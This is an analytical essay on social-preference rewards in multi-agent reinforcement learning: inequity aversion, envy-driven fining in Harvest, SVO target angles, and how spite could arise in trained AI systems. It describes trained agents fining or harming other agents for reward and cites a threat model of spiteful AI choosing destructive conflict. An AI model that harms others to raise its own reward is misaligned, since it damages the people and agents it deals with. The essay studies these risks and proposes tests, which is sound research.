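People may be inclined to destroy wealth for the sake of equality even if doing so is not good in any way. Moral philosophers debate this as levelling down. Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, raised the levelling-down objection against telic egalitarianism, the view that it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. According to Lang's *Levelling down revisited*, the objection is that this view seems to imply that the badness of inequality disappears however equality comes about. Making the better-off poorer would then be an improvement in one respect, even if it helped nobody.

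The usual reply is that equality is one value among several, and that levelling down makes the outcome worse overall because it also destroys welfare, which matters more. Parfit (2012) rejects this reply, arguing that a theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be implausible about which facts make an outcome better. Other egalitarians reject a premise they see behind the objection, that one situation can't be better than another unless it is better for someone. *Teleological egalitarianism vs. the slogan* (2005) discusses Larry Temkin's argument that this principle would also rule out values such as freedom, rights and desert, but defends the principle on the ground that what is good for people can explain freedom and rights but not equality of outcome.

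The reply that equality is only one of several values doesn't work for an inequity-averse agent. An egalitarian who makes it must give some weight to the welfare that levelling down destroys, but the Fehr–Schmidt utility gives it none, because another agent's payoff counts only through the gaps between payoffs. An agent that is behind therefore gains from a richer agent's loss unless it has to give up enough of its own payoff to outweigh that gain, and in Take apples it gives up nothing.

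### Agents with unequal pay

The agents in Harvest and Cleanup were identical, so a gap in payoffs was at least a rough sign that someone was taking more than their share. Hughes and colleagues warned in 2018 that games with asymmetric outcomes would need care in choosing which agents get which preferences. Demir and colleagues tested such games in 2026, with ten training runs per condition. In their version of Harvest, an apple is worth 1.5 to half of the agents and 0.5 to the rest, so those who get 0.5 fall behind even if all ten behave identically. The beam doesn't take reward from its target, but removes the target from the game for 25 steps.

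When the low-paid agents stopped moving under inequity aversion, the high-paid agents took the remaining apples, so a term that penalizes inequality produced a group in which half the members earned nothing. The size of the penalties may explain this training failure. With the weights in this experiment, each apple that a high-paid agent eats gives every low-paid agent behind it about 4.2 in penalties over the following steps, while a low-paid agent that eats an apple receives a direct reward of 0.5. Most of a low-paid agent's reward signal therefore depends on other agents, and it may never learn the value of its own moves. The experiment did not test this conjecture.

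Demir and colleagues also trained agents with a social value orientation whose target was equality with the rest of the group. Returns were higher than under inequity aversion, and agents spent less time removed from the game. Low-paid and high-paid agents fired at others about equally often, but the high-paid agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues infer that the low-paid agents targeted the high-paid ones to narrow the gap. They do have an incentive to do this, because an agent that is out of the game earns nothing, and after 25 steps its smoothed reward falls to about 6% of its earlier value.

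The evidence for deliberate aiming is indirect, though. An agent that spends more time among the apples is also more likely to get hit, whoever fires. Demir and colleagues explain the high-paid agents' time-outs under inequity aversion this way, because the idle low-paid agents stayed away from the apples. Position could also explain some of the gap here. Counting who hit whom would show whether the aiming was deliberate.

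Their other game, Coins, has two players, each with its own colour. Normally, an agent earns 1 for taking any coin and loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour. With unequal pay, the two agents earn 0.5 and 1.5 per coin and lose 1 and 3 respectively. Selfish agents took every coin they could, and their average return fell to zero, as the payoffs imply when both collect at random. Inequity aversion led to some cooperation but coped badly with the unequal pay, especially for the high-paid agent. This may be because, under the formula, the low-paid agent closes the gap by 3.5 when it takes a coin of the other's colour but by only 0.5 when it takes one of its own, and it earns the same either way.

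Social value orientation barely improved on selfish learning in this game. Unequal rewards can't fully explain this, because even the best settings for social value orientation did worse than inequity aversion when Demir and colleagues rewarded both agents equally.

They also tried equal rewards with unequal abilities. In Harvest, they gave half of the agents a wider beam. Inequity aversion raised returns compared with selfish learning but widened the gap between the two types of agent. In Coins, one agent could take a coin of the other colour to make only coins of its own colour appear for 25 steps. Among selfish learners this backfired, because the other agent collected most of the new coins. Inequity aversion did better than selfish learning there too.

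### Three corrections and what rescaling assumes

Demir and colleagues blame the comparison of raw rewards, and they changed the two prosocial terms in three ways. The main change rescales each agent's smoothed reward to its own range:

rescaled e = (e − lowest e so far) / (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the penalties use it in place of e. The extrinsic reward stays as it was.

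One example is a prisoner's dilemma in which one prisoner has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If both cooperate, the first-time offender serves 1 year and the repeat offender serves 6. If the repeat offender defects while the other cooperates, the first-time offender serves 3 years and the repeat offender serves 5. Measured in years, defection narrows the gap from 5 to 2, so envy gives the repeat offender an extra reason to defect. After rescaling, mutual cooperation gives both prisoners 0.67, which leaves no gap. Defection gives the repeat offender 1 and the other 0, so the repeat offender is ahead and incurs guilt.

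The second change gives each agent its own multiplier for the prosocial term, on the principle that agents with more influence on the environment should have stronger social preferences. For inequity aversion in Harvest, Demir and colleagues used a multiplier of 6 for the high-paid and wide-beam agents and 4 for the rest. In Coins they did the reverse, giving 8 to the agent that could control which coins appeared and 13.5 to its ordinary partner. A designer would therefore have to tune these numbers for each game, and Demir and colleagues suggest that future work learn them automatically.

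The last change removes the need to know everyone's reward at all times. An agent reads the rescaled rewards of the agents it can see. For each of the others, it copies the most recent estimate that any visible agent holds. In Harvest, these estimates soon became fairly up to date during training. The method still relies on agents passing on true values, which a designer can ensure in a simulation but perhaps not among agents built by different people.

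With all three changes, both types of agent in Harvest were active, cooperated, and used the beam less than under ordinary inequity aversion. Under social value orientation, high-paid agents no longer spent more time out of the game than low-paid ones. In Coins with unequal pay, both inequity-averse agents learned to take only their own coins. The corrected terms also reduced the differences between agents with unequal abilities, and cooperation generally emerged faster.

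Demir and colleagues tested the three changes only as a package, so their results don't show how much each one contributed. In Coins, every agent sees the whole grid, so local information can't explain the improvement there, which must come from rescaling, the multipliers or both.

Rescaling assumes that differences between agents' reward ranges reflect their roles rather than mistreatment. This is true when the differences come from rewards the designer set, but not when one agent's range is narrow because others have always crowded it out. Suppose that agent's smoothed reward has never exceeded 1, while another's has ranged from 0 to 10. When both are at their own maximums, the rescaled gap is zero and neither is penalized, although one receives ten times as much reward as the other.

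The range also has to reflect normal play. Demir and colleagues found that the ranges settled quickly in training, but none of their games includes a fine of 50. One such fine could stretch an agent's range from 0–10 to about −50 to 10. The difference between eating nothing and eating well would then take up only a sixth of the scale, and the term would hardly respond to it.

Rescaling changes which agents count as ahead, but an envious agent's total reward still rises when one of those agents loses an apple. The low-reward agents in Harvest had less reason to attack because cooperative high-reward agents no longer counted as ahead. An agent that is doing unusually well by its own standards remains a target, whether it got there by overharvesting or by luck.

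## Punishment as deterrence and as spite

A fine can benefit the agent that imposes it through deterrence or spite. In deterrence, the fine makes the target behave better, which later benefits the punisher or the group. In spite, the punisher's total reward rises simply because the target has lost something. An envy term rewards the loss itself, but it can produce useful policing as a by-product when the agents who are ahead are also the ones doing the damage.

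Selfish learners have little reason to police one another. An agent gives up some of its own reward to fire the beam, while everyone benefits if the target then behaves better, so each agent does best to leave the firing to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a second-order dilemma. An envy penalty avoids this problem because an agent gains immediately from hitting someone who is ahead, whether or not anybody's behaviour improves.

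### Policing in Harvest

In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch collects apples faster than agents that hold back, so its smoothed reward rises above theirs while it is still eating. Envious agents then have a reason to fine it. Hughes and colleagues found that groups of five envious agents did much better than selfish ones. Their collective return was higher, they ate more apples, and they collected their rewards later in the episode on average, a sign that the stock lasted. Guilt brought only a small improvement. They attribute this to a noisy guilt signal in Harvest, which depends on the exact layout of the apples and so changes quickly.

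One envious agent among five was enough to sustain the apples. Its four partners had no prosocial reward term, so their restraint most likely came from the fines. This is the best evidence in the 2018 experiments that fining worked as a deterrent.

In Harvest, the envy penalty stopped helping when it was delayed, and this result is harder to interpret. Hughes and colleagues conclude that effective policing requires the penalty to coincide with the overharvesting. That fits deterrence, since a target fined late would learn nothing about what it had done. But a delay also makes it harder for the envious agent to learn that fining others reduces its own penalty, so it may have fined them less often. Comparing the number of fines with and without the delay would show which explanation is right.

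The policing was also very wasteful. Envy raised the number of apples eaten by far more than it raised the collective return, because the fines took away so much reward. Reporting only apples eaten would therefore make envy look much better than it is, although the envious groups in Harvest still ended with a higher return than the selfish ones. A designer can calculate the number of hits from the apples eaten and the collective return. Each hit removes 51 from the collective return, so if a group eats 1,000 apples and ends with a collective return of 490, its agents have landed ten hits.

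Envy brought no such benefit in Cleanup. A fine can discourage overharvesting directly, but agents in Cleanup have to start cleaning. According to Hughes and colleagues, punishment may push them to try new behaviour, but it doesn't make cleaning more attractive. They add that policing can only emerge if agents learn to defect first, as they do in Harvest, whereas agents in Cleanup first learn to cooperate. Hughes and colleagues do not mention the layout of the map, but it may also matter, because a cleaner would probably have to leave the river to fine the agents who are eating.

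Hughes and colleagues also give a short theoretical argument for envy, with the same short-run payoffs as in their argument for guilt, d for a defector and c for a cooperator. If a share f of a large group defects, the average payoff exceeds a cooperator's by f(d − c). The model subtracts k times this gap from each cooperator's payoff and K times the gap from each defector's. K is larger than k because the model assumes that fines fall mainly on defectors. Cooperating is then better only if (K − k)f is above 1, so K must exceed k by more than 1. Even then, some defectors remain, because the fines shrink as the gap does. If K − k is 5, a fifth of the group goes on defecting.

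The assumption about who receives the fines is the weakest part of this argument. Hughes and colleagues suggest that in Harvest the behaviour that avoids a policing agent may be cooperative, and that policing agents avoid hitting each other for fear of retaliation. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither follows from the envy formula, which contains only payoffs.

### One fine, worked through

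Suppose that five agents have α = 5 and β = 0, and that one of them can fine an agent that is ahead of it by g. Only the current step counts. Each unit by which another agent is ahead lowers the punisher's total reward by α/(N−1) = 5/4 = 1.25. The fine lowers the punisher's reward by 1 and the target's by 50. If g is below 49, this removes the target's lead and reduces the envy penalty by 1.25g.

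How much reward the punisher loses by fining depends on the other three agents. If they are far behind, it loses only the 1 deducted for fining. Fining then raises its total reward when 1.25g > 1, which means the target's lead must exceed 0.8 apples. If they are level with the punisher, the deduction also puts it 1 behind each of them, which adds 3 × 1.25 = 3.75 to its envy penalty. The condition becomes 1.25g > 4.75, or a lead of more than 3.8 apples. The threshold is the same if they are ahead, because each of those gaps also widens by 1.

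Here is the calculation for a lead of 5, with the other three level:

| | Punisher's payoff | Target's payoff | Payoff of each of the others | Group total | Punisher's total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fine | 10 | 15 | 10 | 55 | 10 − 1.25 × 5 = 3.75 |
| After the fine | 9 | −35 | 10 | 4 | 9 − 1.25 × 3 = 5.25 |

The punisher gains 1.5 and the group loses 51. Adding the guilt weight of 0.05 from the 2018 experiments would not change the decision, because guilt over a new lead of 44 would subtract only 0.55. Fining the target is also equally rewarding whether it got its five extra apples by stripping a patch or by starting next to a dense one.

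If the target is also envious, the fine gives it a strong incentive to fire back. The target is now 44 behind the punisher and 45 behind each of the others. Fining the punisher would raise its total reward by 50.25, but fining one of the others would raise it by 51.5, because they each have one more apple. Hitting a bystander is therefore more rewarding than hitting the agent that fired. In a group where every agent is envious, one hit could set off a long exchange of fines. Hughes and colleagues do not say whether this happened in Harvest, but it would help explain the heavy losses there, and why some groups fired at one another in Mohamed and colleagues' 2026 experiment.

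Smoothing makes the effect of a fine last longer. With the decay that Demir and colleagues used, a fine of 50 still lowers the target's smoothed reward by 5 after 20 steps. Suppose the target eats fast enough to keep its smoothed reward 5 above the punisher's, and the other agents are well behind. After the fine, the target takes 20 steps to get ahead again. The punisher gives up 1 reward to impose the fine and avoids a penalty of 6.25 per step during that time, or 125 in all.

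The thresholds also fall, because the punisher loses reward only once for imposing the fine, but its envy penalty is lower on many steps. If nobody eats afterwards, fining increases the punisher's total reward above a smoothed lead of about 0.1 instead of 0.8 when the others are far behind, and about 3.1 instead of 3.8 when they are level.

Smoothing can also weaken deterrence. While the target's smoothed reward stays below the punisher's, the punisher gains nothing through the envy term by fining the target again. The target could strip a whole patch in those 20 steps without giving the punisher a reason to fire.

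### Telling deterrence from spite

A designer may well want agents that punish. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023), Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton argue that AI systems should sometimes punish uncooperative behaviour, and that researchers need good tests to distinguish such punishment from spite. They do not specify any tests, but the formula suggests several for agents in a game like Harvest.

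A tester can check whether the fines depend on conduct or income. The two usually go together, so the tester has to separate them, for example by adding two scripted players. One strips patches but gets little reward per apple, while the other earns a lot from a private plot that nobody else can reach. A punisher that deters overharvesting should fine the first player, and an envious one should fine the second.

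An easier version of the test works for agents like those of Hughes and colleagues, which see every player's smoothed reward as a number. The tester can swap the numbers shown for two players without changing how either behaves. If the fines follow the swapped numbers, the agent is responding to income. In both versions, the tester should count hits relative to the time each player spends within range.

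The tester can also check whether fining stops when behaviour improves. A scripted player might strip sparse patches in the first half of an episode and then move to a dense area, where it can eat just as fast without depleting the stock. Its lead over the punisher stays the same, so an envious agent still has a reason to fine it, even though there is no more depletion to deter.

A third test makes deterrence impossible by training the agent from scratch with scripted players that never react to fines. If the agent still learns to fine, it is not because fining improves anyone's behaviour. Training from scratch matters, since an agent trained earlier among partners that did learn may keep fining the scripted players only because its policy is fixed. The Take apples game comes close to this test because the richer agent had no bad behaviour to correct, yet envious agents still pressed the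 button.

A trained agent may show both patterns. Its total reward includes the relief from envy and any apples that deterrence saves later, and the training algorithm doesn't distinguish between them. Training the agent at several values of α, including zero, would show how much of the fining depends on the envy term. If the fining disappears at zero, deterrence alone was not enough to sustain it.

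### Fines between people

People fine one another both to deter and out of spite. The best-known evidence is Fehr and Gächter's 2002 experiment on altruistic punishment (paying to punish others without any material gain). Groups played a public goods game for six rounds without fines and six rounds with them. A fine cost the punisher 1 and took 3 from the target. Contributions fell in the rounds without fines and rose quickly once fines were possible, although players knew they would never meet the same person twice. A punisher therefore could not benefit from making someone cooperate, but the target's later partners could. Because an agent that fines others without any possible gain to itself is not necessarily spiteful, the test with scripted players has to rule out any effect of fines on behaviour.

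Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to negative emotions towards defectors. Critics who reanalysed their data concluded that a dislike of inequality mattered more than the wish to punish defection. The two motives are hard to separate because defectors also earn the most in this game. Dawes and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning incomes at random.

Fining does not always help, even among people. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same experiment with 1,120 students in 16 cities. Groups of four played ten rounds with fines and ten without. Every player received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token invested paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. In the rounds with fines, players could then pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member, and nobody learned who had fined them.

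In some cities, players who had contributed at least as much as the person fining them were fined as heavily as free riders. Herrmann and colleagues call such fines antisocial punishment. Average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment in Athens to 90% in Boston with fines available, and from about 25% to 58% without them. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The option to fine raised contributions in 11 cities, at least weakly significantly, and made no significant difference in the other five.

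Individual groups showed the same pattern. Each extra point of punishment for free riders was associated with about 0.5 more tokens in average contributions, while each extra point of antisocial punishment was associated with about 2.2 fewer, or 1.3 fewer after controlling for differences between cities. These are correlations, but they suggest that antisocial punishment can lower contributions by more than punishing free riders raises them.

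Herrmann and colleagues consider revenge a likely motive in most cities, because players fined in one round spent more on antisocial punishment in the next. They also mention a taste for dominance, a desire to earn more than others, resentment of do-gooders and a wish to make contributors give even more. Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and benefit fraud, and where the rule of law was weaker.

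The envy formula cannot explain the first fine on a contributor. Everyone gets the same return from the project, so before any fines, whoever contributed more has less. But fines can reverse this order. If three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing, the contributors have 24 tokens each and the free rider has 44. If each contributor then spends 3 tokens to fine the free rider, they have 21 each and the free rider has 17. An envious free rider would now gain from taking tokens from the contributors, as the fined agent in Harvest would.

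### Fines between language-model agents

Researchers have run similar games with large language models, which choose their moves after reading a description of the rules and past rounds. In the 2025 experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, a copy could join a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. Each sanction cost 1 token and either gave another member 1 token or took away 3.

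The models used fines less than people do. In the human experiment the study was based on, participants fined others 1.66 times for every reward they gave. Among the models, the ratio ranged from 0.00 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. At that setting, o3-mini had the lowest average payoff of any model, about 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 that universal free-riding would have yielded. Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most, 18.7 of 20 tokens on average, and almost always used rewards rather than fines, while several reasoning models contributed little. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

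The working draft *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested the Qwen 2.5 family on the game that Herrmann and colleagues used. Fines failed as a deterrent, lowering contributions by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens, compared with a rise of about 12 tokens in the human data. Agents that contributed more also received more punishment, but there was almost no retaliation, so revenge cannot account for much of this punishment.

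Teo's wider argument may explain the lack of deterrence. He argues that these models choose a level of cooperation according to the type of game and don't revise their beliefs about the other players from round to round. If so, a fine would have little effect on what its target does next. Neither study tests the formula, because the agents weren't trained on an envy term. They do show that a designer can't assume a sanction that deters people will also deter these agents.

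### How spite could arise in trained systems

Macé and colleagues call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. This includes a general wish to harm others, as well as vengefulness and hostility towards a particular group. The envy term rewards something close to this, but only when the other agent is ahead. A network trained on the term may come to value others' losses, or it may only learn to fire in situations where firing has previously raised its reward.

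The concern of Macé and colleagues is with much more capable systems than the agents in Harvest. A spiteful system would find a destructive conflict less costly, because it would value the damage to its opponent, and it might therefore fight where another system would settle. They describe four ways in which training could produce such a preference:

- Spite can serve as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will accept large losses in order to hurt them, they may give in to its demands. This depends on others being able to tell what the agent prefers.
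- Harming others can be a direct route to a high score, for instance when developers select whichever agent outperforms the rest.
- A system can pick up spite from people, if it learns from demonstrations or preferences that include pointless retaliation.
- A tendency that training rewards for good reasons can generalise badly. Human revenge may be an example. Macé and colleagues quote a review which reports that people set punishments to match the offence more than to prevent future harm, and that they take revenge on partners they will never meet again.

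The envy term belongs with the direct route. Bad generalisation is also a risk in Harvest. Macé and colleagues point out that if the threat of a very harsh punishment makes all agents cooperate, none of them ever carries it out, so training has no opportunity to make it milder. By the same reasoning, a policing agent that has deterred its partners from overharvesting will rarely fire, and may look harmless until it meets a partner that hasn't learned to hold back.

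Proposed remedies for spite include giving agents some reward for benefiting others, selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance, and filtering spiteful behaviour out of training data. Researchers often group a share in others' payoffs and an envy penalty as social preferences, but only the share would fit the first proposal.

The work by Macé and colleagues is conceptual and includes no experiments. They are not confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals had already gone wrong, which is the case that worries them most. Developers would have to predict how early training shapes the system's motives and how those motives develop into its final goals, and nobody can yet do this reliably. Reducing spite might also backfire, because an AI system that shared human values but seemed unwilling to retaliate might get worse deals from its rivals. Macé and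 colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful a system is. They think reducing spite is only moderately more likely to do good than harm.

### Whether spite can sustain fairness

*The evolution of fairness through spite* (Forber and Smead, 2014) gives an argument for spite. It models a population whose members play a simple ultimatum game, in which the proposer offers either half of the money or a smaller share, set at a tenth in most simulations. Strategies that earn more become more common. A spiteful player makes unfair offers and rejects unfair offers from others, which keeps the partner's payoff as low as possible.

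When partners met at random, spite died out. About 71% of simulated populations ended up with everyone making and accepting unfair offers, and on average only 29% of offers were fair. Forber and Smead then made players more likely to meet someone with a different strategy. Harm then fell mainly on competing strategies, so it could give the spiteful strategy a relative advantage. At a bias of 0.15, no population ended up entirely unfair, and the average share of fair offers rose to 61%. It fell to 44% at a bias of 0.30, as spite became more common.

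Fair offers survive in this model because spite has less effect on them. A player who rejects a tenth gives up 0.1 to destroy 0.9, but one who rejects half gives up as much as it destroys. Even so, at a bias of 0.15, most populations became only partly fair, settling into a mixture of spiteful players and players who make fair offers and accept anything. Forber and Smead's equations give a mixture that is about 54% spiteful, in which roughly a quarter of all offers are rejected and the money goes to nobody. Forber and Smead do not regard these rejections as punishment, because unfair offers are so common that they violate no expectation. If everyone made and accepted unfair offers, no money would be lost. As in Harvest, harm can improve how agents behave and still destroy much of the value at stake.

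Forber and Smead's general condition for spite to spread is that the bias must exceed the actor's loss from the harmful act divided by the target's loss. For the fining beam, that ratio is 1/50, or 0.02. In a small population some bias arises automatically, because a player never meets itself. They put this bias at 1/(N−1), which is 0.25 for five players. This suggests that a designer who ran five Harvest agents together and kept the top scorer would select for indiscriminate fining, even without an envy term. Hughes and colleagues trained each agent on its own reward and did not select agents this way.

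## Altruistic and target-share rewards that help nobody

A target-share reward depends on a ratio of payoffs, and that ratio can reach its target while everyone gets poorer. An altruistic reward, which gives an agent a share of others' payoffs, avoids that problem, but it doesn't control who does the work, and selfish partners can exploit the agent.

### The target angle

In social psychology, social value orientation (SVO) describes how a person prefers to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues turned it into a reward term in 2020. They express the division of payoffs as an angle:

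observed angle = atan(others' mean payoff / own payoff)

The angle is 0° if the agent earns everything, 45° if it earns as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others earn anything. The designer sets a target angle, and the agent's total reward is

own payoff − w × |target angle − observed angle|

The angle uses smoothed rewards, as in the work of Hughes and colleagues. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, 45° prosocial and 90° altruistic.

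The angle does not depend on the size of the payoffs. Payoffs of (10, 10) and (1, 1) both produce 45°, so the term gives a prosocial agent no extra reward for raising everyone's payoff from 1 to 10. The agent's only incentive to do so is its own payoff.

An agent can also correct the ratio by harming the other agent. Suppose an agent with a 45° target has a payoff of 4 and the other agent has 8, which gives an angle of about 63°. Destroying 4 of the other's payoff brings the angle to 45° and the penalty to zero. Raising the agent's own payoff to 8 would result in the same penalty.

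The target determines which losses improve the term. The table follows from the formula and assumes that all payoffs are positive.

| Target | A loss to the others improves the term | A loss to the agent itself improves the term |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | Always | Never |
| 45° | When the others' mean is above the agent's payoff | When the others' mean is below the agent's payoff |
| 75° | When the others' mean is above 3.7 times the agent's payoff | When it is below 3.7 times the agent's payoff |
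| 90° | Never | Always |

In the row for 0°, an agent with a positive weight gains slightly from the others' losses, because everything they earn moves the angle away from the target. A designer who needs a purely selfish agent as a baseline has to set the weight to zero.

Negative payoffs cause another problem. In the example with payoffs of 4 and 8, if the poorer agent hits the other with the fining beam, the payoffs become 3 and −42. This moves them far from the target ratio and makes the term worse. But if the other agent fires back, the payoffs become −47 and −43. Their ratio is close to 1, and a plain arctangent gives an angle of 42.5°, closer to the target than before either agent fired. A version of the function that takes the two payoffs separately can distinguish shared losses from shared gains. When both payoffs are zero, the ratio is undefined and the implementer has to choose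 a value.

### Sacrifice without a beneficiary

An altruistic agent can move closer to its target angle by throwing away its own payoff. Suppose it and another agent each have a payoff of 5, and its target is 90°. If it cuts its own payoff to 1, its angle rises from 45° to about 79°, even though the other agent's payoff is still 5.

Whether this raises the total reward depends on the weight. McKee and colleagues used w = 0.2 in HarvestPatch after trying several values. With angles in radians, as arctangent functions usually return them, the shift is 0.59 and the term improves by 0.12. The agent gives up 4 in reward to get this, so the total reward falls, and the term's perverse optimum is not an optimum of the total reward. The sacrifice would raise the total reward only if the weight were above about 6.8.

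Changing the unit of the angle can reverse this result. In degrees, the shift is about 34, so the same weight of 0.2 makes it worth 6.7, and the agent gains overall by discarding four fifths of its payoff. A designer who copies a weight from a paper therefore also has to check the unit.

Smoothing makes sacrifice more attractive, because one missed apple affects the angle for many steps. With the decay and discounting that Demir and colleagues used, the improvements from a single loss of 4 add up to about 0.85, still too little to make up for the loss. Sacrifice is more attractive when everyone is poor, because the same loss then shifts the ratio further. Suppose an altruistic agent has eaten nothing recently and the others average a steady smoothed reward of 1, roughly one apple every nine steps. Eating an apple gives the agent a reward of 1 but moves its angle from 90° to 45°, and the resulting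 penalties add up to about 1.5 before the angle recovers. The agent therefore does better to leave the apple, even if no other agent will ever eat it. At w = 0.1, the value McKee and colleagues used in Cleanup, the penalties add up to about 0.8, so the agent should eat unless the others are even poorer.

In a commons, leaving apples uneaten can help the others, so this incentive may do some good in HarvestPatch, but only because of how apples regrow there. The formula rewards the agent for having less whether or not anyone else ends up with more.

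### What populations with different targets earned

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on HarvestPatch and Cleanup, drawing five agents at random for each episode of 1,000 steps. In each game, they trained four uniform populations at each target of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations per game, in which the agents' targets varied around a mean between 15° and 75°. Equality in the table below runs from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all receive the same.

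| Population | HarvestPatch return | HarvestPatch equality | Cleanup return | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The returns appear to be totals over all 30 agents, because dividing them by 30 gives averages consistent with the median returns that McKee and colleagues report. If so, the altruists' return of 564 in Cleanup is only about 19 per agent.

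Of the uniform populations, the altruists did best in both games, but a few agents earned most of the reward. McKee and colleagues had not expected this inequality. They see it as a variant of the lazy agent problem, in which most of the altruists supported the group and satisfied their target, while a few specialised in collecting apples, which went against their own target but earned them the extrinsic reward.

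The formula makes such a split likely, although the experiment did not test this explanation. Five altruists who earn the same all observe 45°, so each misses the target by 45°, for a total of 225°. If one agent earns everything, it misses by 90° and the other four hit the target, so the total falls to 90°. Both roles are also stable. An agent whose partners earn nothing is already at 0°, so eating more adds no penalty. For an agent that earns nothing, the penalty for eating its first apple may exceed the apple's value.

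The prosocial populations earned almost nothing in Cleanup, and McKee and colleagues do not give a cause. The term may have been too weak to make cleaning worthwhile. They chose its weight by testing only altruistic populations, and it may not suit a 45° target. The term's indifference to scale could also be to blame, since five agents who all earn nearly nothing can be close to 45°, but a weak term is a simpler explanation because the individualistic populations failed too. In HarvestPatch, the prosocial agents did slightly better than the individualistic ones.

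McKee and colleagues attribute the success of the mixed populations to diversity, which they say keeps agents from specialising so narrowly. Their design only partly supports this. They trained no uniform population at 75°, so the mixed populations with that mean had both more varied and less extreme targets than the uniform altruists. The two kinds of population share only one mean, 45°, and there the mixed populations did little better. In HarvestPatch, mixed populations with a wider spread of targets had somewhat higher median returns when the mean was high, but in Cleanup they found no significant effect of this kind. A target somewhat below 90° might explain much of the improvement.

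The term did produce helpful behaviour in some populations. McKee and colleagues observed one successful mixed population per game, each with a mean target of 75°, for 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple of a patch uneaten and kept further away from other agents, which spreads out the harvesting. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and went to the river while apples were still in view, instead of waiting for the orchard to run out. These actions raise others' payoffs, so the agents approached their targets as a designer would want.

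### One name for different formulas

Later papers use the name SVO for a term that behaves quite differently. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, define the agent's reward as

own reward × cos θ + others' mean reward × sin θ

This formula is a weighted sum whose two weights are set by the angle θ, with no target ratio or smoothing. At 45°, an agent with payoffs of (4, 8) sees its reward fall from 8.5 to 5.7 if it destroys 4 of the other's payoff, whereas the 2020 formula rewards it for doing so. At 0° the agent is truly selfish. At 90° its own payoff has a weight of zero, so it neither gains nor loses by burning an apple.

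This version passes the sign test for angles between 0° and 90°. It fails at negative angles because sin θ is negative, so the agent gains whenever the others lose. Madhushani and colleagues used a range of angles, including −15°, to create varied partners to train another agent against.

Mohamed and colleagues also use a weighted sum, but they add it to the agent's ordinary reward, so the agent's own payoff counts twice. At 45°, it always has more weight than the others' average, however large the weight on the added term. Two papers can therefore report results for "SVO at 45°" even though their agents have opposite incentives to harm a richer partner.

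### Weighted sums and who does the work

With a plain weighted sum, an agent never gains by burning its own payoff unless someone else benefits. It can still give up too much for too little. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define the reward of an agent with one partner as

(1 − s) × own payoff + s × partner's payoff

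where s is the agent's degree of prosociality. They write it as α, a letter that here stands for envy. The agent will give up c to provide its partner with b whenever b/c is above (1 − s)/s. At s = 0.5, the partner must gain more than the agent loses, so every sacrifice raises the total. At s = 0.9, the agent would give up 9 apples to provide its partner with anything more than 1. This is not a perverse optimum in the strict sense, because the partner gains, but the pair may lose almost 8 apples. Peysakhovich and Lerer accordingly recommend values of at most 0.5.

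In larger groups, the designer also has to choose between summing the other agents' rewards and averaging them. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that an agent with many partners will largely ignore its own reward if theirs are summed. Averaging makes each partner count for less as the group grows.

Neither choice affects how the work is divided. The average is the same whichever partner gets an apple, so an altruistic agent has no incentive to favor the one who has least. For example, Mohamed and colleagues' five altruistic agents in Clean Up split into eaters and cleaners. The two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. In Commons Harvest, almost all the extra apples from the most productive groups went to one agent.

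The division of labour is clearest in Escape Room, their third game. Each of five agents can stay put, pull a lever or go to a door. An agent that pulls the lever loses 1, and if at least three agents pull at the same step, every agent at the door earns 10. The best possible total is 17, with three agents losing 1 each and two earning 10 each. Selfish agents never learned to pull the lever. Several kinds of agent with a social term reached the best total, but in every successful group the same agents pulled the lever in every episode. Maximising the sum of rewards gives agents no reason to take turns, because the total is 17 whichever three pull the lever.

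### When altruism helps the altruist

The best case for giving players a share in others' payoffs comes from the stag hunt, a game in which the players' interests largely agree. Each of two players chooses to hunt a stag or forage. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's first experiment, a joint hunt earns each player 2, foraging earns 1 whatever the partner does, and hunting alone brings a loss whose size they varied. Both players do best if both hunt, but a player who doubts that its partner will hunt will forage instead, which gives the partner a reason to forage too.

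Suppose hunting alone yields −2. A selfish agent hunts only if it thinks the probability that its partner will hunt is at least 0.75. At s = 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.375, because the agent now also counts the loss its partner takes if left to hunt alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that making either player more prosocial widens the range of starting beliefs from which both end up hunting. Above some value of s, hunting together is the only stable outcome.

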